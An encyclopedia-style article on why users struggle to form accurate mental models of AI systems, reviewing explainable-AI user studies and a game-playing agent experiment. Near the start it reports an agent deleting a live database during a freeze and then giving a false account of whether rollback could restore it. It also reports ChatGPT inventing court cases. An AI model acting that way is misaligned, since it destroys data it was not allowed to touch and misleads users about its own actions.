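# Why users often fail to form coherent mental models of AI systems, and whether the AI's own opacity is to blame

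## Mental models of AI and how they are measured

People who work with an AI system form beliefs about how it operates, such as what information it uses, when it fails, and how far they can trust its output about itself. Psychologists and computer scientists call these beliefs a mental model. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced an output, largely to improve their mental models, but these methods have often failed to do so.

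An incident in July 2025 illustrates the harm a wrong belief can do. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs on a user's instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that should have blocked any change. The agent then replied to Lemkin that the rollback function, which restores an earlier state of a project, would not work. He seems to have believed this, but he was able to recover the data by hand, and the technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin did not publish the whole exchange, so outsiders cannot reconstruct every step. He later told Fortune that, knowing the tools better, he would no longer rely on such a reply without challenging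 it.

Several things could have gone wrong here. The agent may have had no settled representation of what rollback did, in which case Lemkin could not have formed a stable and correct belief about what it knew. It may have had one that he could not inspect and that its reply described inaccurately. Or the guide may already have contained what he needed, and the difficulty lay in how he went about learning the tool. Researchers give similar reasons for why users often fail to form coherent mental models of AI systems. In 2021 a team at Oregon State University suggested that the AI may have no coherent model of its own to convey. Other researchers blame hidden workings and poor explanations, and still others blame the way people learn.

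### Accurate, coherent and useful

A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, which they use to understand and predict what it does. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, describe it as an abstraction of the mechanisms a person expects a system to use for a task, typically built from experience with the system. People run this model in their heads to anticipate behaviour in situations they have not yet seen (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024, *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*). A functional model covers only how the system behaves, while a structural model also covers how it works inside. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that this division no longer covers everything researchers look for, since some studies assume that people understand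 AI by analogy or as something like a person. Mental models also change with use, and Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise most research on people working with AI for treating the human side as fixed.

A mental model is accurate if it matches the system, coherent if further observations of the system do not contradict it, and useful if it leads to good decisions. A model can have some of these properties without the others. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a conference workshop proposal, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should leave out. The agent may read them and send sensitive data to an outside company. The programmer may never see anything that contradicts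 his belief, so it can stay coherent for years while being false and harmful. Lemkin's later rule of thumb, that all AIs "lie", does not describe how AIs work and is wrong about many of their outputs, but it would have been useful because it would have led him to try the rollback function.

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) consider an explanation successful if it leaves a person with a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of behaviour don't contradict. In their simplest example, a child who thinks a ball still exists while hidden under a cup will see nothing to contradict this when the cup is lifted. They also describe a self-driving car that hit a wall after debris on its camera caused it to read a 20 km/h sign as 50. A passenger who accepts that explanation should expect the car to read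 the sign correctly once the lens is clean. If the car still reads 50, that contradicts the passenger's model, which then needs revising.

This criterion does not explicitly require the user's mental model to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations probably cannot be both readable and completely faithful, and that people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of truth. A faithful explanation helps a user form a coherent model, but there are other ways to form one. A contradiction does not count as failure, since the user can adjust the model and test it again. The user stops when a reasonably long search finds no more contradictions, and how long is reasonable depends on what is at stake. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites evidence of such revision from a study of a cooperative word-guessing game, in which people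 tended to change their mental models when they met anomalies.

However, the search for contradictions depends on how ready the person is to count something as one. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had looked for the full text of one and could not find it. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling in the case, reports Schwartz's testimony that he did not think the program could make up a case, and supposed that the decision might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to access. He kept his model free of contradiction by finding another explanation for each piece of contrary evidence. (Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith and disbelieved another part of his testimony, so his account of his own thinking should be treated with some caution.) A criterion based on coherence therefore needs a fairly strict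 test, preferably one that someone other than the user has chosen.

### What people mean by opacity

Writers on AI use the word "opacity" for at least four conditions, including confidentiality and complexity. A bank, for example, may keep the workings of its credit-scoring program secret. Or it may publish everything, but the program may combine too many variables for any applicant to follow the calculation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the XAI programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, takes this distinction from the computer scientist Ed Felten. It matters in practice because disclosing how a program works does not make the program less complex.

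The explanation may also misdescribe how the system works. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the scoring model does not use it. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. An applicant who believes it will form a false mental model of a program that may be regular and even simple.

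The remaining possibility is that the program doesn't work in an orderly way. Its scores for nearly identical applicants might jump up and down, with no pattern that could be described in much less space than the full list of applicants and scores. An applicant could then be given an entirely true explanation and still be unable to guess the next score.

A system is opaque, in the strict sense, if people cannot follow its workings, whether because they are secret or because they are complicated. An opaque system may still be orderly. Opacity and orderliness are properties of the system, while faithfulness is a property of its explanations. An ordinary user will have trouble telling whether his confusion comes from opacity, an unfaithful explanation or a disorderly system. Martens and colleagues give the example of SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each input contributed to an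 output. If someone runs it twice with different random starting points, it can produce two different lists of important factors for the same decision by the same model. An applicant who received both lists might well conclude that the bank's program was erratic, although the variation came from the explanation method. A better explanation method would fix this problem but would not help if the program really were erratic.

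### The main kinds of explanation

SHAP is a feature attribution method, which means it assigns each input a number for its influence on the output. Saliency maps show similar information as a heat map laid over a picture or a game screen. Explanations by example show the user comparable cases or a counterfactual, which is a slightly altered case with a different result. A counterfactual might show, for instance, that a loan applicant would have been approved with an income above a certain figure. Rule-based explanations state the conditions under which the system gives a certain output. Explanations in words include a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer.

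Any of these explanations can be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the system's overall behaviour. Many come from a second algorithm that runs after the first and approximates it from outside. LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and sometimes fits a simpler model to the results. Koujalgi and colleagues note that fitting this second model does not involve examining the inside of the original, so its faithfulness to the original always needs checking.

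### Three ways of measuring a mental model

Researchers have to infer a person's mental model from what the person says or does. Their methods include interviews, thinking aloud, drawing, card sorting and comprehension scales. Sanchez and colleagues argue that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Three approaches matter most for judging whether a user has understood an AI.

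Researchers most often measure mental models with prediction tasks, in which they show participants a situation and ask what the system will do next. They may instead ask participants to describe how the system works and score the answers against a rubric that lists the correct elements, as the Oregon State team did in 2021. A third method is diagnosis, in which participants must find a fault in the system or pick out behaviour that does not fit. Mueller and colleagues thought diagnosis tasks were promising because they make people explore the system. They also recommended following prediction tasks with interviews.

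Testing a user's predictions and asking for a description can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A mail filter marks a message as spam if the sender is missing from the user's address book and the message contains a link. Anna has used it for a month and believes that it marks everything from strangers. A researcher asks her to predict what it will do with 20 messages: nine from people she knows, ten from strangers with links, and one from a stranger without a link. She is wrong only about the last, so she scores 95 per cent. Then he asks her to describe the filter. His rubric gives one mark for mentioning the sender, one for mentioning links, and one for saying that the filter requires both conditions. She mentions only the sender and gets one mark out of three.

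Finally, he shows her a fraudulent message that the filter let through, which came from a stranger and contained a telephone number but no link. Anna wrongly concludes that the fraudster must have got into her address book and goes to delete him, which doesn't fix the problem.

Her high score in prediction also depended on the researcher's choice of messages. If he had used five from acquaintances, five from strangers with links and ten from strangers without, she would have scored 50 per cent with the same beliefs. A prediction test measures understanding only over the cases it contains, and everyday cases may never involve the point on which the user is mistaken. Descriptions favour people who write well and miss what a user knows from practice but cannot put into words. Diagnosis is closest to what a worried user has to do, but researchers can score it only if they know the fault themselves.

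### Loss in Value

Even with well-chosen cases, marking each prediction right or wrong can hide how close people came. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people watch a program play an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe, on a board of 36 squares with four in a row to win. Eight groups saw different combinations of three explanatory displays, or none. At four points, participants had to predict the program's next square. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, but when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, a better explanation can hardly change the scores. On the second prediction, 61.6 per cent of participants chose the same square, which the program rated among its four best, yet they were marked wrong just like people who had picked a hopeless square.

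The researchers therefore proposed to give partial credit based on the program's own ratings. For every square, the program estimated its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Loss in Value compares two of these ratings:

Loss in Value = rating of the square the program chose − rating of the square the participant predicted

A correct prediction scores zero, as does a prediction of another square that the program rated equally good. At the first prediction, the program rated its best square 0.2118 and its second-best 0.2009, so a participant who named the second-best lost 0.0109. At the second prediction, the ratings were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake led to a loss of 0.0427. Both predictions were one place off in the ranking, but the first loss was about a quarter of the second because the program's top two ratings were much closer together.

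The finer scales added little in this first trial. Right-or-wrong marking had found no significant difference between groups, and the new analysis found only one, on a related measure based on ranks (p = 0.042). A second analysis, of older data from 124 people watching a game with only four options, found none. Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value* (2025), learned more from the measure by examining individual predictions. Their 69 participants watched a similar game and each made 17 predictions; 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised version. Right-or-wrong marking showed a difference between the two versions on one prediction, while Loss in Value showed a difference on six. The researchers identified these differences from plotted data and did not test each one statistically, so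 the count of six is only suggestive. They attributed the differences to a list, added in the revised version, of the program's five top-rated moves at its previous turn. On three of the six predictions, the game had changed little since that turn, and choosing from the list usually worked. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and participants who had seen the list picked one of its outdated moves significantly more often than those who had not. The list therefore helped participants on some predictions and misled them on others, which right-or-wrong marking mostly failed to show.

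Loss in Value only works with systems that rate their options, and some systems output only a choice. It can also overstate how well skilled players understand the program. A competent program rates good moves highly, so a participant who knows the game will tend to lose little even if they have learned nothing about the program. Hamid and colleagues also scored participants' written accounts of how the program worked. The better participants know the task, the more a second measure of this kind is needed.

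## What user studies have found

Explanations have helped people understand AI systems on some tasks, but on many others researchers have found no benefit, and sometimes harm. Explanations helped most consistently when people had to discover that a system relied on the wrong part of its input. They have mostly failed to help people work out why a system confuses two similar things. Most of these studies used neural networks built for a single job, such as sorting photographs, and even the recent studies used models far weaker than the chatbots of 2026.

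### Predicting a classifier's outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict the outputs of two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Researchers call a system simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs. One classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course.

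In several earlier tests, participants predicted an output while looking at an explanation of that same output, and many explanations give the answer away. Hase and Bansal avoided this with two tests. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case and the classifier's output, then predicted the output for a slightly altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The researchers also balanced the cases so that nobody could score well just by assuming that the classifier was correct.

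They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME is the feature attribution method described earlier. Anchor gives a condition under which the output almost always stays the same. Prototype shows the most similar case the classifier has stored. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output, and Composite combines the other four. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures split the answers by classifier, and the last two split the same answers by test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

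| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were significant. Even these are weak evidence, because about one in 20 would reach the usual threshold by chance if no explanation worked. But the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of five points. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason. Their results are stronger evidence against a large, general benefit than against a small one.

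One of their test cases shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The review classifier rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's explanation of the original rating was the single word "bittersweet". Participants could learn from it that the word was enough for a positive rating, but not what would happen without the word. The rating turned negative, which participants predicted correctly only 7 times out of 13 across all five kinds of explanation.

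Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they gave higher ratings. Composite explanations were among the best rated but did not significantly improve predictions. Asking users whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

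Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that everyone in Hase and Bansal's study had seen the explanations second, so practice could have affected the results. Practice normally raises later scores, so it might explain some of the improvements but is unlikely to explain why other scores did not improve. Colin and colleagues ran a larger study of image classifiers in which each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the roughly 720 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new pictures shown without explanations.

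The explanations were heat maps from six attribution methods. One group saw no map, and another saw a placebo map computed from the picture without using the classifier. If the placebo had worked as well as the real maps, the benefit would have come from giving people something extra to look at.

The first classifier was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, participants who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of its outputs, compared with 62.9 per cent for those without maps and 61.4 per cent for those with the placebo. The second classifier distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The best method raised participants' last-round accuracy from 78.6 to 86.3 per cent. The third classifier often confused kit foxes with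 red foxes, and no method helped participants predict its outputs. In the last round, those without maps got 58.8 per cent right, and the groups with real maps scored between 54.1 and 62.6 per cent.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image matter but not which features of those parts. If a map highlights snow, most people can guess the rule. If it highlights a fox's ears, the classifier may be using their length, their shape or the colour of the fur. The researchers found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. Unfaithful maps did not seem to be the problem, because some of the least helpful methods on the first two tasks scored among the best on a standard measure of faithfulness, although researchers dispute how good such measures are. This account is provisional because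 it rests on only three tasks. It also leaves open whether the fox classifier followed a regular rule that the maps could not convey or had no simple rule, since participants would have done equally badly either way.

### Noticing what a system has lost

In the husky study, people had to discover a rule. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) gave users a task that should have been easier than that. They had to tell when a system that answers questions about pictures, and gives its reasons in words, had lost its ability to see colour.

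Sieker and colleagues gave the systems either a colour picture or a greyscale copy. Participants always saw the colour picture and did not know about the copies. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly from the colour picture and wrongly from the greyscale one, so that they could attribute every error to the missing colour. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' explanations. For each answer, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes, materials and the general scene, and how competent it was overall.

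The researchers expected explanations to expose the fault, so that the rating for colour would stay low or fall, but explanations raised all the ratings. When the systems worked from greyscale pictures, their average rating for recognising colours was 1.7 to 1.8 without explanations and 1.9 to 2.4 with them, depending on the system. One reason is that the explanations mentioned colours the systems could not have detected. For a picture of a park-like scene in summer, one system wrongly answered that the season was autumn, and its explanation cited green trees and dry grass. The systems could often guess a colour from the context, since trees are usually green, so their explanations did not show that colour information was missing.

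However, the explanations may have helped some participants who saw computer-generated scenes of simple objects to locate the fault, even though they rated the system more highly overall. Participants without explanations already rated colour slightly below the other abilities. On the computer-generated scenes, the gap between colour and the average of the other three abilities grew from about 0.3 points without explanations to about 0.65 with them. On photographs, it shrank from about 0.2 to 0.1. Sieker and colleagues consider the differences small and the evidence that explanations helped weak.

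The design also limits what we can learn from the study about mental models. Each participant saw answers from a mixture of systems, some with colour and some without, so that they wouldn't get used to one pattern. This meant nobody could get to know a single system over time, as an ordinary user would. The systems were also old for a 2024 study. Two of the three used a reduced version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the third dates from 2018.

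### Making decisions with an AI

Most people use an AI to help them decide something, not to predict its outputs, and they may pay little attention to its explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two uses with a simulated AI whose answers they had written. It judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right three times out of four.

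In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

Participants predicted the AI's answers correctly 64 per cent of the time whether its explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, but most trusted and preferred the version with similar meals. When they had to judge the meals themselves, most trusted and preferred the version that listed ingredients. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw similar meals still answered correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw ingredients. Accuracy on the prediction task had not revealed this difference,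 and most participants judging the meals preferred the version that helped them less when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand different amounts of thought, because people must study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do but can judge a meal without reading them. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants study the explanations more closely. If so, studies of mental models that ask users to think aloud may make them look more attentive than they usually are.

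The explanations in this study also improved people's decisions. People who received advice with explanations judged 74 per cent of the meals correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those who received advice alone and 46 per cent for those who had no AI. Only 19 people received advice alone, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Following the AI every time would have given a score of 75 per cent, so the explanations helped people use its advice but did not make them more accurate than the AI alone.

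### The tasks and users that benefit

Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers, published between 2016 and 2024. Forty-seven of them compared people who saw the maps with people who did not. Of these, 55 per cent found a benefit, 70 per cent found no effect and 30 per cent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Müller warns against reading much into them, since they do not show how large or consistent each effect was. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

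The results become more orderly when she sorts them by task. Maps were most reliably useful for finding a bias or a bug, as with the huskies and wolves. They also helped people learn to tell apart similar categories, such as species, when a teaching program used the maps as feedback during training. They consistently failed to help people understand why a classifier mistook one category for another. The results were also poor when people had to predict the classifier's output, which is the most direct test of a mental model. Two of those studies found no help, one found harm, and in the others any benefit depended on the details of the task, the classifier or the explanation.

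Maps tended to help people assess the AI when its output was wrong, but they helped people classify the picture themselves only when the output was correct. Several studies found that maps made people more willing to accept the AI's output even when it was wrong.

The review has less information about who benefits. At least 62 per cent of the studies used laypeople, 9 per cent used experts in the subject of the pictures and 6 per cent used AI experts. In interviews, professional AI developers said that maps helped them spot when a model relied on unreasonable features, but they tended to stop looking once they had found one plausible fault. Maps usually did not help doctors classify medical images, and in one study they led specialists to see disease in normal pictures. Expertise in the subject therefore does not seem enough to make an explanation useful. The developers may have benefited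 because they were looking for faults, the task that maps suit best.

Müller also summarises broader reviews of other kinds of explanation. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with an AI that gave explanations than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave none. The accuracy gain that Buçinca and colleagues found therefore differs from the average result. Fok and Weld concluded in 2023 that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to check whether the AI is right. Both reviews measured the quality of people's decisions, which can stay the same while their understanding improves. The reverse happened in the meal study, where decisions differed even though prediction scores were equal.

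### How often researchers test explanations on people

Researchers have never tried most explanation methods on users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The team read these 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54 per cent) reported testing their explanations on people. Those 128 are 0.7 per cent of all the papers found. Suh told her employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

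The figure of 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" next to a word such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 50 participants". Müller found, while collecting her own material, that abstracts often leave out user studies. The 18,254 papers probably also include many that apply an existing method and make no claim about what people understand. Suh and colleagues answer that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the true figure would be only 7 per cent. In an earlier survey of 300 papers at leading AI conferences, Nauta and colleagues found that one in five included a test of their methods on users. The true share depends on which papers one counts, but on any of these estimates most papers contain no such test.

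Some of the 128 tests were also very weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on only two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. Hase and Bansal's ratings suggest that a favourable answer to such a question is weak evidence that users could predict the system.

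Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls for better user studies, analysed 607 XAI papers that included them. This is nearly five times the number that Suh and colleagues found, which again suggests that their search missed many. Pičulin and colleagues concluded that most of the studies fell short on comparisons with a baseline or placebo explanations, and did not closely reflect real users and applications. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether participants would have learned just as much from the system's outputs alone. A placebo guards against crediting an explanation's content with an effect that comes from being shown any explanation, even an uninformative one. In the leaf task that Colin and colleagues used, the placebo group scored 80.2 per cent in the last round, slightly above the 78.6 per cent of the group without maps, though the difference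 may be chance.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong et al., 2022) surveys 97 core papers with user studies, mainly from the leading conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction. It covers trust, understanding, usability and performance. According to Müller, Rong and colleagues found mixed effects on performance, but the relevant studies were too few and too different to explain why. A larger collection of papers has not so far produced a clearer answer, because researchers rarely repeat the same task with the same measure on different systems.

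The "low success rate" of explanations is therefore a judgement from scattered results. The closest to a measured rate is Müller's 55 per cent, which covers one kind of explanation for one kind of AI. She counted a study as a success if it found any benefit. The figure may also be too high, because about half of the publications she reviewed had added a user study to a paper about a new technical method, and researchers have little reason to publicise a test in which their own method failed. Other researchers have chosen to test popular methods on difficult tasks, which would bias the record the other way.

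Many specialists doubt that explanations help users. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), researchers concluded from their own user studies that popular general-purpose explanation methods do not improve people's performance on the real tasks for which others had developed them. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark* goes further, saying the whole field has a reputation for largely missing its goal. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that explanations do not reliably improve people's predictions or decisions and that their effect depends heavily on the task. There is hardly any such evidence about users who spend months with one system, since most participants in these experiments were laypeople who used an unfamiliar system for a few minutes.

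## The view that the AI has no coherent model to convey

The idea that users fail to understand an AI because the AI itself has no coherent model grew out of an experiment with a computer game. A team at Oregon State University tested two kinds of explanation, separately and together, and no version helped in every situation. The team later speculated that the program they had been explaining might be part of the problem. The experiment could not test this because every participant watched the same program, but it does point to other possible explanations for the results.

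### An experiment with a game-playing agent

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 124 people recruited at a university. The study excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half the participants studied engineering, and 78 per cent had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, in which players command units on a map. The researchers built a much simpler game of this kind so that all participants would consider the same few decisions.

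In the game, an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each turn, it must attack an object in one quadrant. The objects include forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. After destroying its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when it dies. Large forts can earn the agent more points than small ones but can also do it more damage.

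Participants watched the agent make 14 decisions over four rounds. Before each decision, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what it did, together with any explanation their group received. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw a display called reward bars, and one saw both. Each group had 30 to 32 members. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

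### How the agent chose its target

The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games and gradually adjusting its estimates of the points each action would bring. Researchers write such an estimate as Q(s,a), the total future points the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, with later points counting for less. Most agents of this type learn a single number for each action, so their estimates show which action ranks highest but not why.

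Anderson and colleagues therefore divided the points into six types: damage to enemy forts, destruction of enemy forts, the same two for friendly forts, and the same two for towns and cities. A separate neural network learned an estimate Q_c(s,a) for each type c. To choose a target, the agent first feeds the map to all six networks. Each network produces one estimate for each of the four possible attacks, which makes 24 numbers. The agent then adds up the six estimates for each attack:

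Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Finally, it chooses the attack with the largest sum. It never predicts what the next map will look like, so it is a model-free agent, which scores its actions directly. A model-based agent would predict the situations that could follow each action and search through them for a good plan.

The agent acquired its estimates over 30,000 practice games. After each action, it updated them by this rule:

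Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [R_c(s,a) + γ Q_c(s′,a′)]

Here R_c(s,a) is the number of points of type c that the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The learning rate α, which was 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, which was 0.9, reduces the weight of later points. Suppose the estimate for destroying enemy forts is 60, the attack earns 100 points of that type, and the estimate for the next situation and action is 50. The target is then 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145. The estimate moves a tenth of the way from 60 to 145 and becomes 68.5.

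Reward bars show the 24 numbers as a bar chart so that a user can compare the attacks type by type. The following example uses invented numbers and covers only two attacks.

| Type of points | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +50 | +35 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | +90 | +110 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −20 | −30 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −15 | −25 |
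| Towns and cities damaged | −5 | −10 |
| Towns and cities destroyed | −10 | −20 |
| Sum | +90 | +60 |

The agent attacks the large fort because that option scores 90 and the small fort scores 60. From the bars, a user can see that the small fort scores slightly higher on enemy forts alone, by 145 to 140, but has a lower total because it carries greater expected losses among friends. The tank would survive the fight at the small fort in better health and go on to play more maps, where it might harm its own side.

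The real agent had a flaw of this kind. During training it sometimes picked an action at random to see what would happen, and some of these actions hit friends. The update rule built the resulting losses into the agent's estimates. After training, the random actions stopped, and the agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had an alternative, but many of its estimates still included heavy losses from doing so. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and regard it as a type of bug.

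To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much an estimate changed. The objects that affected the estimate most appeared brightest. Participants who received both explanations had 24 bars on the screen and five maps for each bar.

### What the participants learned

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw none (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues do not print the average scores, but their table for this test implies a difference of about 23 marks, where 100 was full credit, or about 0.74 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. Neither explanation by itself produced a significant improvement over the control group.

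When the researchers also pooled the groups, the 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than the 62 who did not (p = 0.012). The difference was about 0.46 standard deviations, by the same calculation. The advantage of seeing saliency maps was smaller, at about 0.31 standard deviations, and did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086). Only eight people noticed the agent's paranoia, and all of them had seen reward bars.

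Despite these gains, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that participants with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

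How well people predicted the agent's next attack depended mostly on the situation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations were right. One was decision 5, where the map contained only one enemy. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At decision 6, someone without explanations correctly expected an attack on the enemy with the least health, while someone with both explanations tried to weigh several factors from the maps and chose the wrong target.

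Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the session. But everyone saw the decisions in the same order, and two of the hardest came near the end, so participants could have understood the agent better by then and still scored no higher.

Some of the errors also arose where the agent's behaviour was regular but went against what people expected of a sensible player. Enemy tanks appeared at decisions 3, 4 and 7. The agent attacked the tank at decision 3, when it was the only enemy on the map, and ignored the tanks at the other two. At decision 4, 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, many of them because they expected the agent to finish off a weak tank or protect a friendly city. A short rule covers all three cases: the agent ignores enemy tanks if it can attack any other enemy. This may be because none of the six types of points relates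 to enemy tanks. People who saw reward bars did better on all three decisions, which suggests that the bars helped them see the rule.

### How the team marked the descriptions

The scores for describing the agent depend on what Anderson and colleagues counted as a correct description. They based their marking scheme on four principles, worth 25 marks each, that the designers wanted the agent to follow: act consistently, maximise its score, attack enemies rather than friends, and prefer large and healthy targets. Participants could earn extra marks for finer points, such as ten for noticing the paranoia, and lose marks for mistakes.

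A principle that designers want a program to follow may not describe what it does. If the agent departed from one of the four principles, a participant who noticed this would lose marks for being right. For the third principle, the team reported that the agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. They gave no comparable evidence for the fourth, which seems to have been a tendency with exceptions. The agent attacked the enemy with the least health at decision 6, and passed over the strongest at decisions 10 and 12. Participants still lost five marks if they wrote that the agent focused on weak targets. The participant with the best-scoring answer in the study wrote that the agent had decided to "always attack the largest base with the most health", which decision 6 appears to contradict.

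The trained agent was consistent in the narrow sense that it would always make the same choice on exactly the same map. But users who call a program consistent usually mean that it treats similar situations alike. Under the marking scheme, a participant who decided that the agent's choices followed no pattern would miss the 25 marks for the principle of consistency and lose another 15 for saying that it behaved arbitrarily. Those 40 marks exceed the difference between the group with both explanations and the control group. But participants who wrote that the agent's policy might be too complex to generalise still received the 25 marks.

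This probably had little effect on the comparison between groups, because few participants seem to have thought the agent disorderly. In explaining their predictions, participants made only about three remarks in the entire study that called it random or baseless, including one that described it as "rogue and insane". The marks for maximising the score matter more. Of the 46 people who mentioned this principle, 36 had seen reward bars, which display the expected points directly. This gave those who saw the bars an average advantage of about ten marks. Some of them may have understood the agent better, while others may have just described the display. The team tried different weights for the extra marks and deductions, which had little effect on the comparison, but did not test the four principles themselves.

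### The hypothesis as an argument

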